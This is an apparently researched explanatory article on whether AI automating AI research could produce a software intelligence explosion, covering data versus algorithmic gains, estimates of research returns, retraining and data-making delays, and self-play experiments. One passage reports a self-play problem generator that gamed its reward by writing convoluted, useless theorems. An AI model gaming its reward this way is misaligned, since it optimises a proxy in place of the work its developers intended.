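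Part of this gain is an artefact of how compute is counted. DistilBERT's 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and including it brings the total to 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation therefore speeds up measured progress among followers without advancing the leader. Another reason for doubt, according to Ho, is that some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

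Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those factors equal 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from the recipe, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

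The gain comes from the quality of the data rather than the quantity, since a Chinchilla-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion.

The two-thirds figure is less certain than it looks, though. Patel and Han also report the improvement from changing recipe and data together, which was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they must overlap. Data's share of the doublings in the 15-fold gain is 92% if its improvement is counted first and 52% if it is counted last. Either way, data accounts for at least half the doublings, at this scale and on these tests.

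Small models have little capacity to spare, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also suspect that model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible. The choice of test also affects the results. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than older web text, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

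### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers the rival explanation. It tries to account for the estimate in Ho's 2024 study that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model, but these explained very little of the gain. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so they overlapped, as in Patel and Han's results. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

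They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Assuming reducible loss falls as a power of compute, the fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget nearly doubles the transformer's compute advantage.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain comes to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year:

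| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| From OpenAI's 2020 scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else included | 2.6 |

The first two, whose value depends on scale, supply 88% of the gain in doublings.

That is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the target lies about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the data. Even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the two exponents is off by a quarter in either direction. The general finding that a better architecture can be worth more at larger scale is easier to believe than any of the specific factors.

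Some measured software progress may really have come from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how this could happen by comparing one sequence of ever-larger models with two baselines. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, even if researchers invent nothing during those years, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

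None of this counts against Millidge, because the experiments could not have detected an effect of better data. Every model was trained on the same web text and judged by its prediction error on that text, not by its performance on tasks. Using other people's studies, the paper estimates that better datasets contributed at most a factor of three, which it leaves out of its total. That total would have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000. Better data might explain the gap, but so might better tokenizers or a small error in the exponents. Fogelson has since said that the team doesn't claim data must make up the difference.

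One of the two big gains also depends on data, in a way that is easy to miss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule in the paper's version calls for about 43 billion tokens and the Chinchilla rule for about 210 billion. A developer could get the 3.7-fold compute saving only by finding about five times as much text.

Ho thinks both explanations are partly true. Capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. In an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, gains that depend on scale would mostly stop growing, but gains from data would continue if AI could keep producing better data.

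### What the explosion models assume

Forethought's 2025 model, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, defines software as every source of AI progress other than compute, including data, algorithms and fine-tuning. The model starts when AI takes over all AI research. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether the pace rises or falls, and r declines as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

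Their median r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached it by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition:

- doubled, to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable
- raised to 4 for improvements made after the main training run
- lowered to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing
- lowered to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which to find new methods
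- lowered to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would be gone by 2030

The fourth step anticipates the argument about scale. No step deals with data, and the paper states that it doesn't model whether AI improves software by writing synthetic data or by designing algorithms.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r more directly. Under the growth equation, when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used existing estimates of the average yearly efficiency gain in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to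 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields extended well below 1.

Paper counts are a crude measure of effort because they miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and people who train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year (a factor of three), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96.

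That figure assumes compute keeps growing. If only the number of AI researchers can grow, Ho and Whitfill's simplest model includes only the third of the effect that comes from labour, and all their estimates of r fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Researchers therefore already disagreed seriously about r before anyone removed data's contribution from it.

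### Subtracting data from r

Suppose that a share s of past software progress, counted in doublings, came from data that AI labour can't reproduce. Only the remaining doublings were a return on research effort. If effort grew at the same rate as before, then:

adjusted r = (1 − s) × r

Progress accelerates only if the adjusted r is above 1, which requires s to be less than 1 − 1/r. That limit is about 17% for an r of 1.2 and about 47% for an r of 1.9.

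Patel and Han's two-thirds exceeds both limits, but it isn't an estimate of s. It includes data improvements that an AI system could have made. If data supplied two-thirds of all progress, the question becomes how much of that two-thirds AI labour could not reproduce:

| Estimated r | Acceleration ends if irreproducible data exceeds this share of all progress | The same limit as a share of data progress |
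|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.9 | 47% | 71% |
| 4.0 | 75% | Never reached |

The last row replaces the threefold yearly progress behind the language-model estimate with Ho's tenfold. This roughly doubles r, which is proportional to the growth rate. Data is still a concern, because it probably contributes more to the tenfold figure. The threefold figure comes from prediction error in pretraining, which may only weakly reflect better data, while the tenfold figure also covers later training and performance on benchmarks. If the whole difference were due to data that AI could not reproduce, s would be 52% and the adjusted r would return to 1.9.

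The discount hardly applies to Davidson and Houlden's starting figure of 1.4, which comes from image classifiers trained on a fixed dataset. However, it is uncertain whether that figure applies to language models.

How much the discount slows progress depends on the rest of the model. Chan and colleagues average across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. With an s of 20%, applied by raising β, the first doubling takes 5.6 months, each later one takes 91% as long as the one before, and the tenfold rise takes about four and a half years. With an s of 28%, the pace never rises tenfold.

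In Davidson and Houlden's model, the same discount has less effect in the short run, because most of the early speed comes from the initial jump. With their median assumptions, and ignoring the gradual decline in r, ten doublings of software take a little over three months. With an s of 20%, r falls to 0.96 and progress no longer accelerates, but the ten doublings still take only about five months.

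### Whether AI labour can reproduce the gains

In an online discussion of the model, a reader objected to counting better data as software progress. The reader argued that much recent progress came from scaling up compute until it could use the large amount of text that already existed, and that more researchers, human or automated, could not find another internet's worth of text. Davidson agreed that not thinking carefully about data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion.

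He also replied that AI systems would have to find or make data themselves, by tapping unused sources, building virtual environments and recording their own work on tasks. They were unlikely to find anything as easy to use as the internet. But he argued that the internet doesn't focus on the skills that matter for real work, and that abundant AI labour could write a curriculum that does.

The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured offers some support for this. It came mostly from extracting and selecting web text, and the best collection used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han cite AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do this kind of work by changing the data, training a small model, and keeping what helps. AI may well be able to reproduce most of that gain. Ho and Whitfill likewise say that a large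 role for data would make an explosion less likely, but add in a footnote that AI could filter data, check it, and build better training problems.

But repeating the past improvement is not enough, because an explosion needs further doublings. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock more carefully must eventually stop producing gains. After that, the relevant data is the other kind Millidge describes, the answers and reasoning that laboratories buy from doctors, scientists and other experts. AI labour could replace those experts where it is already as good as they are, though human-quality examples may limit the gains. To Millidge, the spending on experts suggested that a system that needs them to cover each skill one by one lacks something essential about learning, and he lengthened his timelines slightly.

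Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the limit on software progress depends on the same issue. They treat the human brain as short of training data, with about 10¹⁴ connections and only about 10⁹ seconds of experience, and suggest that a learner with more data could match it using 10 to 100,000 times less compute. They add a further factor of 3 to 300 for better data quality. In an exchange about Forethought's paper, Davidson called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative", and the reader he was answering then asked why the second factor could not be three thousand or three million. Both factors count as gains in software efficiency, but AI researchers could achieve them only by producing the data.

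## Retraining time and the time needed to make new data

In the growth equation of most takeoff models, AI researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a better training method or dataset doesn't improve an existing model until the developer trains the model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. A common objection to the intelligence explosion is therefore that years of progress can't fit into a few months if each new model takes months to train.

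Suppose a developer finishes a 100-day training run, and software efficiency then doubles. The formula for effective compute multiplies all past training compute by current efficiency, so effective compute also doubles, but the model itself has not improved. To get the benefit, the developer must either start again, which takes another 100 days on the same chips, or continue training the old model with the better method, which takes 50 days.

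### From five doublings to six

Davidson examined the objection in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first asked how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. In the growth equation, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the answer is:

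N = 1/(λ − β)

Davidson roughly estimated N at 5, though he thought it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. If N is 5, software becomes 32 times as efficient before the pace of progress doubles.

This treats AI development as a single step, improving the software. Davidson added retraining as a second step and assumed that the developer finishes one before starting the other. Doubling the overall pace then means halving the time for both. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the time it takes to improve the software. A sixth halves the training time if developers use it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute as they normally would. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five.

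With Davidson's estimate, acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario where N is 1, retraining doubles it to 2. Adding 1 to N can't turn accelerating progress into slowing progress, but data that AI can't reproduce can, by pushing r below 1.

Retraining also matters less when a lack of data has already weakened the feedback loop. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, N is about 2.6, and retraining increases it by 39%. If 20% of past software progress came from data that AI can't reproduce, N is about 7.3, and retraining increases it by 14%.

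Davidson overstates the delay by assuming that the steps don't overlap, since researchers keep improving software while a model trains. However, he also assumes that developers can finish training faster by spreading it over more chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that this has limits because some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten this sequence. A method that halves the total computation might therefore save less than half the time.

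### What happens if training still takes 100 days

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model. It starts when a developer has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. In the version without retraining, the developer then puts all of that computing power into finding better algorithms, which take effect immediately. In the version with retraining, half goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually training the AI. The model weights each FLOP of training by the efficiency of the algorithms on the day the developer uses it, and the AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to the weighted total.

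Progress is slow at first because the new training adds little to the original 100 days. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200 days. (Davidson describes the last figure as a 100-fold increase in his text, but his table shows a 13-fold one.) Better AI then finds better algorithms, which make further training more effective.

Davidson measured how long software efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model:

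| N | Initial software doubling time | Without retraining | With a 100-day initial run | With a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The explosion takes about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months when AI takes over the research. He thought finishing that quickly was much more plausible if training runs had already shortened to a month or less.

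These delays are far longer than the 20% in his other calculation because the spreadsheet assumes a sudden change, in which software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training still takes as long as it did then. The other calculation assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research.

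Until 2025, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But developers have a reason to reverse this trend if progress speeds up. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that very long runs lose out to runs that start later with better chips and algorithms. If chips and software together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that finishes on a given date has effective compute proportional to:

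L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L is 1/g. With Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of a threefold yearly gain from software and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, that length is 8.6 months. If software efficiency doubled every month, as it roughly does at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet, it would be about six weeks. This suggests that a developer would have given up 100-day runs by then, and that retraining would lengthen the explosion by a factor closer to two than to three.

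There is also some evidence that acceleration is gradual. METR investigated Anthropic and found that its AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, but redacted its reasoning. The need to train new models evidently did not prevent this speed-up. But the speed-up doesn't test Davidson's estimate of N, because AI was still taking over research from people.

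### Generation time

Davidson's spreadsheet can reach infinity because its continual training has no minimum duration. Ord instead models the feedback loop as a series of separate passes, each lasting one "generation time". He proves that growth in such a loop reaches a vertical asymptote only if capability grows without bound and generation times approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite period. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, there is no asymptote, however much each pass adds.

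The table shows four simple cases, each starting with a one-year pass:

| Generation time | Time for 10 passes | Time for 100 passes | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | No |
| 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | No |
| 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | Yes, at 2 years |
| Halves each time, but never below 1 month | 2.4 years | 9.9 years | No |

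In the second case, generation times approach zero, but too slowly, so the total time grows without limit. The third case follows the same pattern as an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers take two years to double computer speeds, they can use the faster machines to do the second doubling in one year and the third in six months, and would reach infinite speed after four years.

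Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. But progress can still be fast with a minimum generation time. If each pass doubles capability, then in the fourth case capability eventually doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold each year. If later passes add proportionally more than earlier ones, progress can keep accelerating without reaching an asymptote.

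Loops also differ greatly in length. Ord estimates that AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

### Data-making as a timed step

Davidson's loop has no separate step for making data. Suppose we add one, in which the developer makes new data for each model after improving the software and before training. If AI does all the work, better software also speeds up this step. By Davidson's reasoning, halving the time needed to make data requires one more software doubling, so the pace of progress doubles after seven doublings instead of six. The extra doubling might not be necessary, because a smaller model that is just as capable takes less compute both to train and to generate data. This example assumes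 that the data AI makes is good enough to train its successors.

If making the data takes a fixed amount of time, the outcome is different. Suppose the first pass takes twelve months, with six for software research, three for data and three for training, and that each new model halves the time for research and training. (This is a generous assumption, since by Davidson's count it requires software to become 64 times as efficient with each generation.)

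| Generation | Data-making time also halves | Data-making always takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 5.3 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 | 0.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 0.02 months | 3.0 months |
| Total for ten generations | 24 months | 48 months |

The fixed step adds less than four months over the first three generations but two years over the first ten, by which point nearly all the time is spent waiting for data. A step that takes up only a quarter of the loop today could therefore become the main constraint later.

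A developer can sometimes get data from human experts sooner by hiring more people and dividing the work among them, but recording how a team carries out a month-long project takes at least a month. Physical experiments have a similar limit. A laboratory can get far more data by running a thousand cell cultures at once, but the cells won't grow any faster.

The total delay also depends on whether the developer can start collecting data before the previous model is ready. Measurements of how a factory runs don't depend on the latest model, so a developer could collect data for several generations at the same time, and most of the waiting would overlap with other work. But if experts have to correct the latest model's mistakes, they can't begin until it exists, and the delays add up as they do in the table.

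Forecasters have modelled a related fixed delay. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same forecasting group and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks.

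Although there is a wait before each new model is used, the total delay is only a few times the length of one wait. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. A wait for data can slow progress more, because the developer can't train the better model at all without the necessary data, whereas in the first case the better model already exists.

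A step that speeds up less than the rest of the loop can also delay a forecast. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to include a skill that is hard to train because it is hard to check: judging whether improvements on research tests will carry over to real uses. When this skill improved as quickly as other research judgement, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts was June 2027. When it improved a sixth as fast, the date moved 20 months later, to February 2029. This is one person's model, and the lower rate is an assumption.

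### Improving a model without starting again

Some improvements don't require a new training run, such as better prompts, better tools and methods that let a model run on less compute. Davidson's version without retraining suits these improvements. He left them out of his version with retraining, and thought they could allow a very fast takeoff without training new models from scratch.

Ord is more doubtful about the quickest loops, such as an AI system repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold. He expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes the system good at research. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvements after the main training run, or more efficient training, can reduce the delay.

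Developers can also continue training an existing model with better methods or new data. This saves more time when the improvement is small. If a new method is 10% more efficient, about 9 more days of training would bring the model from the earlier example up to the level of a new 100-day run. It would take 50 days if the method is twice as efficient, and 90 days if it is ten times as efficient. Continued training therefore works best for frequent small improvements. It is also a natural way to add new data, but some changes to a model's architecture require starting again.

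New base models, the models that pretraining produces, still seem to be important. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses an OpenAI graph showing that the company's pretraining loss had improved much faster over roughly the past year. A developer that only improved old models would miss these gains.

However, postponing one pretraining run may delay AI progress very little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's modelling suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Other research continues during the delay, and the run can start with better software.

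Release dates don't show how long a model generation takes. In early 2025, Davidson put the gap between new frontier models at one to two years. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI publications about GPT-5.6 from July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra from September, two months apart. That is less than the three months a large training run can take, but OpenAI could have trained the models at the same time or built both on the same base model. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

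## When AI research outgrows human-made data

Shorter training runs speed up AI progress only if each new model has better training data than the last. So far, most of that data has come from people. In his September 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson considers what happens to a software intelligence explosion once AI researchers have learned what they can from human-made data. He concludes that the explosion would be slower, but AI progress would still accelerate.

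His argument covers the period after AI has become about as useful for research as people are. He is less confident about the time before that. Code is plentiful but records of good research taste are not, so a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Quantity, quality and the paradigm tax

Davidson doesn't expect data quantity to hold back the explosion. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so one can extrapolate that progress without assuming a growing dataset. Researchers have needed ever more experiments to keep up the pace of progress, but they can run them on the same data. Because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, developers could not process orders of magnitude more data even if they had it.

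This is true of methods that extract more from each token, but not of improvements that work best in larger training runs with more text. Davidson counts this reliance on larger runs as a compute bottleneck. If software progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, and he thinks this could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

He takes data quality more seriously. He uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Examples at about this level include an expert's recording of how to design a machine-learning experiment and an exercise in rebuilding a complex piece of real software. Developers have been moving towards the ceiling, first by filtering out bad text and then by hiring specialists. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about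 $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

Above the ceiling, AI has to construct data better than any that exists. It might think for a long time about each demonstration, so that the next model can learn to produce work of that quality quickly. It can also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Human experts already write such problems without being able to solve them, so the ceiling isn't a hard limit. But constructing data takes more work and compute than collecting what people already know.

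Human-made data also has a coverage problem, because successful AI research changes what an AI researcher needs to know. Davidson starts the explosion at the point where a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He expects those systems to be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but much worse at learning from little data. According to a footnote in the Forethought article, today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and code files as well as the original paper.

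When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be no large body of writing about it. The AI systems may then be worse at research with the new technique than with the old one. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. Adding the systems' own write-up to the training data would help only a little, because they learn inefficiently and need to see an idea used in many contexts. Either AI has to generate those examples, or researchers have to find a training method that needs fewer of them.

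Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. In his example, without these problems, AI takes four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so progress still accelerates. He adds that data quality is already near its ceiling in many areas. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the ceiling probably has little effect.

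### A constant handicap and a growing one

The conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. In the growth equation, extra work on data means that each unit of research effort achieves less, which amounts to dividing δ by some number h. With AI doing all the research:

growth rate of A = (δ/h) k^λ A^(λ−β)

If h is 1.5, every doubling of software efficiency takes 50% longer. The exponent on A is still λ − β and r is still λ/β, so a constant handicap of any size can't turn acceleration into a slowdown.

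Now suppose that improving the data gets harder as software advances, so that h = A^γ. Then:

growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β−γ)

The returns to research effort fall from λ/β to λ/(β + γ), and acceleration ends once γ reaches λ − β. In his note on retraining, Davidson estimated that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, so λ − β is about 0.2. Since 2^0.2 is about 1.15, a handicap that grows by 15% with each doubling of software efficiency is enough to end acceleration. This threshold is 41% if the pace doubles after two doublings of efficiency, and 7% if it doubles after ten.

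The table uses Davidson's estimate of five and assumes that the first doubling would take a month without any handicap:

| Handicap from data | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Length of the 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 months | 7.2 months | 2 days |
| Constant, 50% | 8.7 months | 10.9 months | 3 days |
| Grows 10% per doubling | 8.3 months | 13.7 months | 13 days |
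| Grows 15% per doubling | 10 months | 20 months | 1 month |
| Grows 20% per doubling | 12.3 months | 31 months | 2.3 months |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. Over that range, Davidson's guess that the explosion would take at most twice as long holds if the handicap grows by about 10% per doubling, but not if it grows by 15%. Over the first ten doublings, the handicap that grows by 10% adds slightly less time than the constant one. Developers could therefore be well into an explosion before the difference became obvious.

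A growth rate of 15% is not extreme. At that rate, improving the data becomes four times as hard while software becomes a thousand times as efficient. If AI has to carry out a whole task to make one training example, a fourfold increase in the length of the tasks it needs to practise would have this effect.

Data is only part of the research effort. If it takes up half of the effort at first and gets 20% harder to improve with each doubling, progress accelerates for about six doublings before it starts to slow. By then, data takes up about three-quarters of the effort. Where data was already getting harder to improve, estimates of β include some of the increase in difficulty, so a modeller should add only the part that is new.

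The handicap could also shrink. Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI learns from new material about as efficiently as people do, though he doesn't expect that until late in the explosion. He also describes a version of the ceiling that would raise r. If quality has been getting steadily harder to improve on the way up to the ceiling, the historical trend already includes that growing difficulty, and progress would be easier than the trend implies once the difficulty stopped growing. He leans against this version because constructing data seems very different from collecting it. This version also assumes that the difficulty stops growing above the ceiling, which nobody has shown.

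Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same distinction with a different model. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI capability to research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, improvements amplify one another. Higher baseline productivity speeds up progress but doesn't change this number, just as a constant handicap leaves r alone. (If capability is the logarithm of A, the number is r.)

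In Burtsev's model, difficulty eventually grows faster than the feedback, unless a new architecture or theory opens up more room for improvement. For Davidson, a new architecture would also bring a new paradigm tax, so it could both help and hinder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a brief period of amplification ends well before human-level AI but still cuts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years to 12. He chose the numbers for illustration, since nobody has directly measured either the feedback or the growth in difficulty.

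### Evidence from self-play

The most relevant experiments involve self-play, in which an AI system makes its own training material by playing against itself or setting itself problems. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned chess and shogi without any human games. Transformer notes that it mastered chess in four hours. In a board game, the rules identify the winner with certainty and the opponent automatically improves as the player does, but a language model also has to invent the problems.

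In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then practises working out the output, the input or the program from the other information. It earns no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves. For other problems, the reward is higher the less often it solves them.

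This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On the kinds of task used in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Several models trained on human-selected maths problems still scored higher on the mathematics tests.

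So a model can find useful practice problems without anyone choosing them. But the experiment is weak evidence about the human-quality ceiling, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and still failed most competition problems that people solved long ago.

Some of the systems that followed quickly ran into limits. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions that leave another copy unsure of the answer. R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026). Other systems went back to outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists one that uses labelled examples and another that bases its questions on documents. One reason, according to *Search Self-play* (2025), is that earlier methods couldn't go beyond what the model already knew. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most of the work also stays within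 fields where answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

A model's progress can plateau before it has run out of things to learn. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, traced one such plateau to the part of the system that writes problems for the solver. Its reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, so it learned to write convoluted problems that were difficult but useless for training. Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or".

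The researchers added a guide, a third copy of the model that scores each problem on its clarity and its relevance to a theorem the solver has not yet proved. They ran the system for 200 rounds on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their fitted curve levels off at a solve rate 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, because its training run had produced 6.3 million outputs by then, while the large model had made only about 13,000 attempts.

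This result supports Davidson's view that better methods can get past a plateau, but people still contributed a lot. The theorems came from a human collection, and the researchers read the generated problems, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions until it penalised those flaws. Even with the guide, the curve levels off, though that may be a limit of this model or this method.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further by starting with untrained models. A generator writes small computer programs, and a learner predicts their output. The generator receives a reward when a program's output pushes the learner further in the direction of its recent improvement. The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

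The learner never trained on natural data, although the researchers used some to choose the training settings. Its predictions of real text, images and audio still improved steadily with compute. The generator also improved with training, since new learners made better predictions after training on the same amount of data from generators that had trained for longer.

The part of the error that self-play could remove fell at a rate comparable to that of training directly on natural data. Cutting that part by a given percentage therefore took a similar multiple of compute either way, as would be expected if the handicap were constant rather than growing. But the self-play curves level off at a higher error, because no amount of computation reveals particular facts about the world. As a model approaches that level, the compute it needs to match one trained on natural data rises without limit.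 Cowsik and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, so the curves might look different at useful sizes.

AI research involves general skills and specific facts, such as how a new architecture behaves at large scale. A developer can discover those facts by running experiments, so the cost of the data depends on the cost of the experiments.

None of these studies measured how h changes as software improves. This would require recording how much work each further efficiency gain takes with self-made data and with human data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests, some of which would isolate the role of data in software gains.

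### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the necessary data exists. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills people learn through experience, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating research projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has carried out, so models may have no data to learn it from, however efficiently they learn.

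Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work. He suspects that developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt would fail, and that such delays would lengthen takeoff by several years. Chipmaking is a poor test of a software intelligence explosion, which by definition doesn't need better chips, but the same problem could arise with recordings of AI researchers.

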